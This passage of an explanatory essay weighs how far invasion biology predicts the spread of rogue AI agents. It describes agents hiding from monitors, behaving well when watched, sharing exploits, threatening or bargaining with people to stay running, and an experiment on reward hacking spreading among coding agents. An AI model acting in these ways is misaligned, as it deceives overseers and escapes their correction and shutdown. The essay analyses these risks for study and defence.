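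Developers could instead screen each model and withhold the weights of those that fail. The base-rate problem would apply too, because if few models are dangerous, many that a screen rejects will be harmless. But far fewer powerful models than garden plants appear each year, so assessors could spend months on each one. Lodge and colleagues say assessments that long are rarely practical for species. One of the most useful clues in plant screening is whether a species has invaded elsewhere, but no AI model yet has a record of invading anywhere.

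## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

### A test for arguments by analogy

The fact that rabbits and AI agents can both multiply doesn't justify applying every finding about rabbits to agents. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out three requirements for a good argument by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally linked to the one being inferred, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. So a finding about invasive species applies to AI agents only if whatever caused it is also at work among the agents.

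The myxoma virus became milder because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to spread it. An AI agent that needed days on a computer before it could copy itself would face a similar trade-off, since wrecking the machine early would leave it with fewer copies. An agent that copied itself within an hour could wreck the machine afterwards without reducing the number of copies it made, so we shouldn't expect it to become milder.

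An analogy needs a shared cause, however many other similarities the two cases have. For example, some people take the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a sign that Mars could support life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer planet was probably more habitable because cold hinders life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hesse's causal requirement as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in the laboratory and lightning resembled that electricity in twelve other ways. Franklin knew of no cause connecting those twelve similarities to the attraction, but they were still a good reason to do the experiment. Likewise, a loose parallel with invasive species may help researchers choose what to test, even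 if it can't predict the results.

The same equation can describe two systems that have little physical resemblance. Voltage and current in a wire obey an equation of the same form as pressure and flow in a pipe. Exponential growth describes anything that gains and loses members in proportion to its numbers, and the logistic equation fitted the spread of the Code Red worm. But researchers have to check the assumptions each time, such as Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that computing power never runs short.

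Rabbits spread across Australia at 100 kilometres a year because of how they breed and move, and lags in plant invasions average 40 years partly because of climate, soil and pollinators. None of these causes affects software, so neither number is even a rough guide to AI agents.

### Agents that plan and hide

Unlike a plant in a lag phase, an AI agent might be deliberately waiting for people to stop monitoring it. It could copy itself slowly until it had access to many machines, stay inactive during a search, or behave well whenever it seemed to be observed. Such planning would make agents more dangerous than the comparison suggests, because low counts and quiet periods would be weaker evidence of safety than they are for plants.

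The best reply is that hiding gets harder as a population grows. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of giving itself away. Ten instances have a 97% chance of going unnoticed for a month, but a thousand have only a 5% chance. The instances could lower the risk by doing less, but then the population would grow more slowly. Still, one discovery exposes the whole population only if defenders realise that there are more instances and know how to look for them.

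### Identical copies and shared discoveries

Copies of one agent share its weaknesses, which can make eradication more likely. Suppose defenders face 1,000 instances and have a method with a 90% chance of working against any given one. If the instances differ enough for the outcomes to be independent, about 100 will survive, and the chance of removing them all is practically zero. If they are identical and the method works on all of them or none, defenders have a 90% chance of removing them all. The expected number of survivors is 100 in both cases.

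Attacking agents also benefit from being similar, because what one learns may work for all of them. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up a message board where they shared the weaknesses they had found. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that if agents reuse one another's discoveries, their useful work could grow with the square of the group's size. This would reduce the critical size in the earlier example from 463 to about 86.

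But a rogue population needn't consist of identical copies. It could recruit agents that run on other models, and even copies of one model would differ in their notes and tools. A mixed population would be harder to eliminate with a single method, though its agents might also find it harder to share discoveries.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI could pass on traits it had acquired and improve itself by design, so its improvements needn't come from random mutation either. Suppose one agent in 10,000 knows a way past some security software, and every agent that knows it teaches it to one more agent each day. Most of the population will know it after 13 days, without any births or deaths. In the earlier rabbit example, resistance to the disease became common only after six deadly outbreaks.

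Being able to pass traits directly to one another makes agents more dangerous than rabbits, though this has a partial parallel in nature, since bacteria also pass genes to cells that aren't their offspring. Agents can share notes and tools more easily than changes to the model itself, because an agent can copy a text file instantly, while retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power.

### Cheating that spreads by example

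Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the problem.

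Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, apparently because their instructions mentioned that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

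Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Agents may take acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and there was no label on its work, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

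Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These networks are weaker evidence of contagion than the team experiments. Each network had 191 agents, not counting those Vaid had scripted, so 11% is about 21 cheaters in the first round after the planted cheat. Only six agents could see the planted cheater, so most of the 21 can't have copied it. Some probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. When networks worked on a different problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions.

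The habit also carried over weakly, if at all, to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went straight on to a different problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be chance. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results may not extend to something as different as breaking into computers.

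Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found fraudulent mathematical proofs in a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. Unwanted behaviour also seems to have spread among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them more than it changed them.

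Invasion biology mostly counts individuals, so it is little help when a dangerous behavior spreads among existing agents. Such a behavior could go from rare to common in an afternoon even if a company kept its number of agents constant and none of them escaped.

### A habitat that people run

Rabbits in Australia live in a habitat that lasts without human upkeep, but AI agents run on computers that need electricity, repairs and network connections, which people supply and can withdraw. People can also change the software on millions of machines, and they have no comparable way to change a habitat's soil. These differences make agents less dangerous than the comparison suggests, and they weaken the expectation that an established invader is usually there to stay.

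People depend on the machines that rogue agents would use, so those machines are hard to shut down. A hospital can't simply turn off its network, and the Conficker worm survived for years on computers whose owners could have cleaned them. People may even want to keep the agents. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that the people who control AI systems already protect them, improve them and obtain resources for them because they want what the systems can do. People might do the same for a rogue agent that earned money for whoever hosted it, as they do for attractive garden plants.

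Defenders have AI too, and Boudry expects obedient AIs to hunt feral ones. Boudry concedes in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals faced a uniquely intelligent species, while feral AIs would have to contend with domesticated AIs. This is a good reason to doubt that agents would find victims as naive as those the brown tree snake found on Guam. But defending AIs help only where somebody installs them and lets them act, and few owners of cheap TV boxes will do that.

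AI agents could multiply much faster than invasive species. Officials in Darwin treated the first marina 11 days after divers found the invading mussels, which is unusually fast for a government. A population of agents that doubled every three days would grow nearly 13-fold in that time. Ecological advice to act within a few years therefore has to be converted into doublings before it can be applied to agents. A pest that doubles yearly takes four years to double four times, while these agents would take 12 days.

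Nobody has observed agents doubling that fast outside a test, though, and software can block an intruder within seconds. People take longer, because they have to decide to disconnect a customer, obtain a court order or persuade a foreign company to act, and faster software can't do those things for them.

### Power, bargaining and goals

Invasive species take land, food and lives, but they never seek power over people or negotiate with them. AI agents could pay people to host them, threaten to publish stolen files, or argue in public that they should be left running. People who defended Italy's grey squirrels stopped an eradication on their own initiative, and AI agents could ask people to defend them.

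This makes agents more dangerous in a way that counting instances doesn't measure, because one agent with leverage over the right official could matter more than a million on TV boxes. People could bargain with agents, which they can't do with rats, but they would have no obvious way to enforce a deal or to know whether the instance they were talking to could speak for the others.

Some researchers doubt that present AI has goals of its own. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that living things harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue only the goals that people assign. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, Denis and Raymond Noble argue that only biological agents can be responsible for what they do, and that AI as now conceived poses no threat of becoming a responsible agent. According to the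 editorial *What AI Can Learn from Biology*, these arguments first appeared in 2019, in a forum that De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019) called *Future Threats*, before anyone had built agents like today's.

In a more recent version of the argument, Estep says that a language model's goals keep changing as different people use it, and that it has no built-in drive to reproduce. Estep thinks reports of models trying to preserve themselves are better explained as imitation of human writing.

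These are good reasons not to assume that an agent wants to survive, as an animal in some sense does, but much weaker reasons to think that agents couldn't spread. The Code Red worm had no goals and still infected more than 359,000 computers, and a person can give an agent the goal of replicating in a single prompt. An agent that is only imitating a fugitive may be just as hard to find as one that really wants to escape. The argument does weaken the expectation that agents will start replicating without being told to, or will pursue power consistently over a long time.

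Hossaini warns that somebody could build machines that seek energy and reproduce, and that these could be invasive long before they were very intelligent. Hossaini proposes banning AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, but the ban wouldn't cover agents on hijacked computers, where the owner pays for the electricity.

### Worms, epidemics, cancer and symbiosis

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, and worms are probably the best model for the first hours of an outbreak. They spread through the same habitat as rogue AIs would and face the same defenders, and their outbreaks are precisely recorded. But most worms can't change their methods, and they run on almost any computer, so their history is a poor guide to a population that learns and needs powerful hardware.

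An epidemic model treats each computer as vulnerable, infected or immune, which suits agents that hijack machines. Defenders can also use it to work out how many computers to make immune. If each infected computer would infect R others when all are vulnerable, and is equally likely to infect any of them, an outbreak can't grow once more than 1 − 1/R of the computers are immune. With an R of 3, that is just over two-thirds of them. The model also fits the spread of cheating. It fits much less well if agents rent computers openly, since there is no infection to cure.

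Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolving AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long been evolving in wild animals, while AI has only ever been domesticated. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accepted this and said they meant that people already knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have regulated them in advance. On that reading, the comparison is about prevention and doesn't depend on how AI has evolved.

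An introduced species arrives from outside, but an AI agent starts inside the company that made it, with passwords and permissions it needs for its work. In this respect, a rogue agent would be more like a cancer. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that began in one animal's cells and now pass between animals as independent lineages. Such cancers are rare, because most tumours die with their host. Similarly, an agent that does damage inside its developer's systems may have no way to outlive them.

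Rainey is more interested in symbiosis. Complex cells began as a partnership between two microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost its independence and most of its genes. If people and AI came to reproduce as a unit, people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. This is speculative, as Rainey acknowledges, but a model based on invasion biology would leave out this danger, because nothing would escape, nobody would raise an alarm, and people wouldn't want to eradicate a partner they had come to need.

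Invasion biology has an advantage over records of worms and epidemics because ecologists have also studied failed introductions. They have lists, though incomplete, of released birds that died out, whereas nobody names a worm that infected only a few computers. Ecologists also have decades of evidence on what happens to a population after the first outbreak.

### How the differences affect the findings

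The number of rows on each side of this table doesn't show where the balance lies, because one difference could outweigh all the others.

| Difference | Effect on the danger | Findings it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may plan, hide and time their growth | Greater | Low counts and quiet periods as signs of safety |
| Identical copies share the same flaws | Less if defenders find a flaw, greater if they don't | Estimates that treat founders or survivors as independent |
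| Agents share discoveries | Greater | Critical sizes estimated from groups that share less |
| Agents can design improvements and pass them sideways | Greater | The time that resistance takes to evolve |
| Behaviour spreads without reproduction | Greater, though early warnings help | Risk estimates that count only individuals |
| People build, power and can alter the habitat | Less, if they are willing to act | The persistence of established invaders |
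| Defenders have AI | Less, where somebody installs it | The slow adaptation of naive natives |
| Generations may last hours or days | Greater | Lengths of lags and deadlines for a rapid response |
| Agents could bargain with people, threaten them or seek power | Greater | Success rates of eradication, and harm predicted from numbers alone |
| Present AI may have no lasting goals of its own | Less, unless people supply the goals | The expectation that a released population will keep trying to reproduce |
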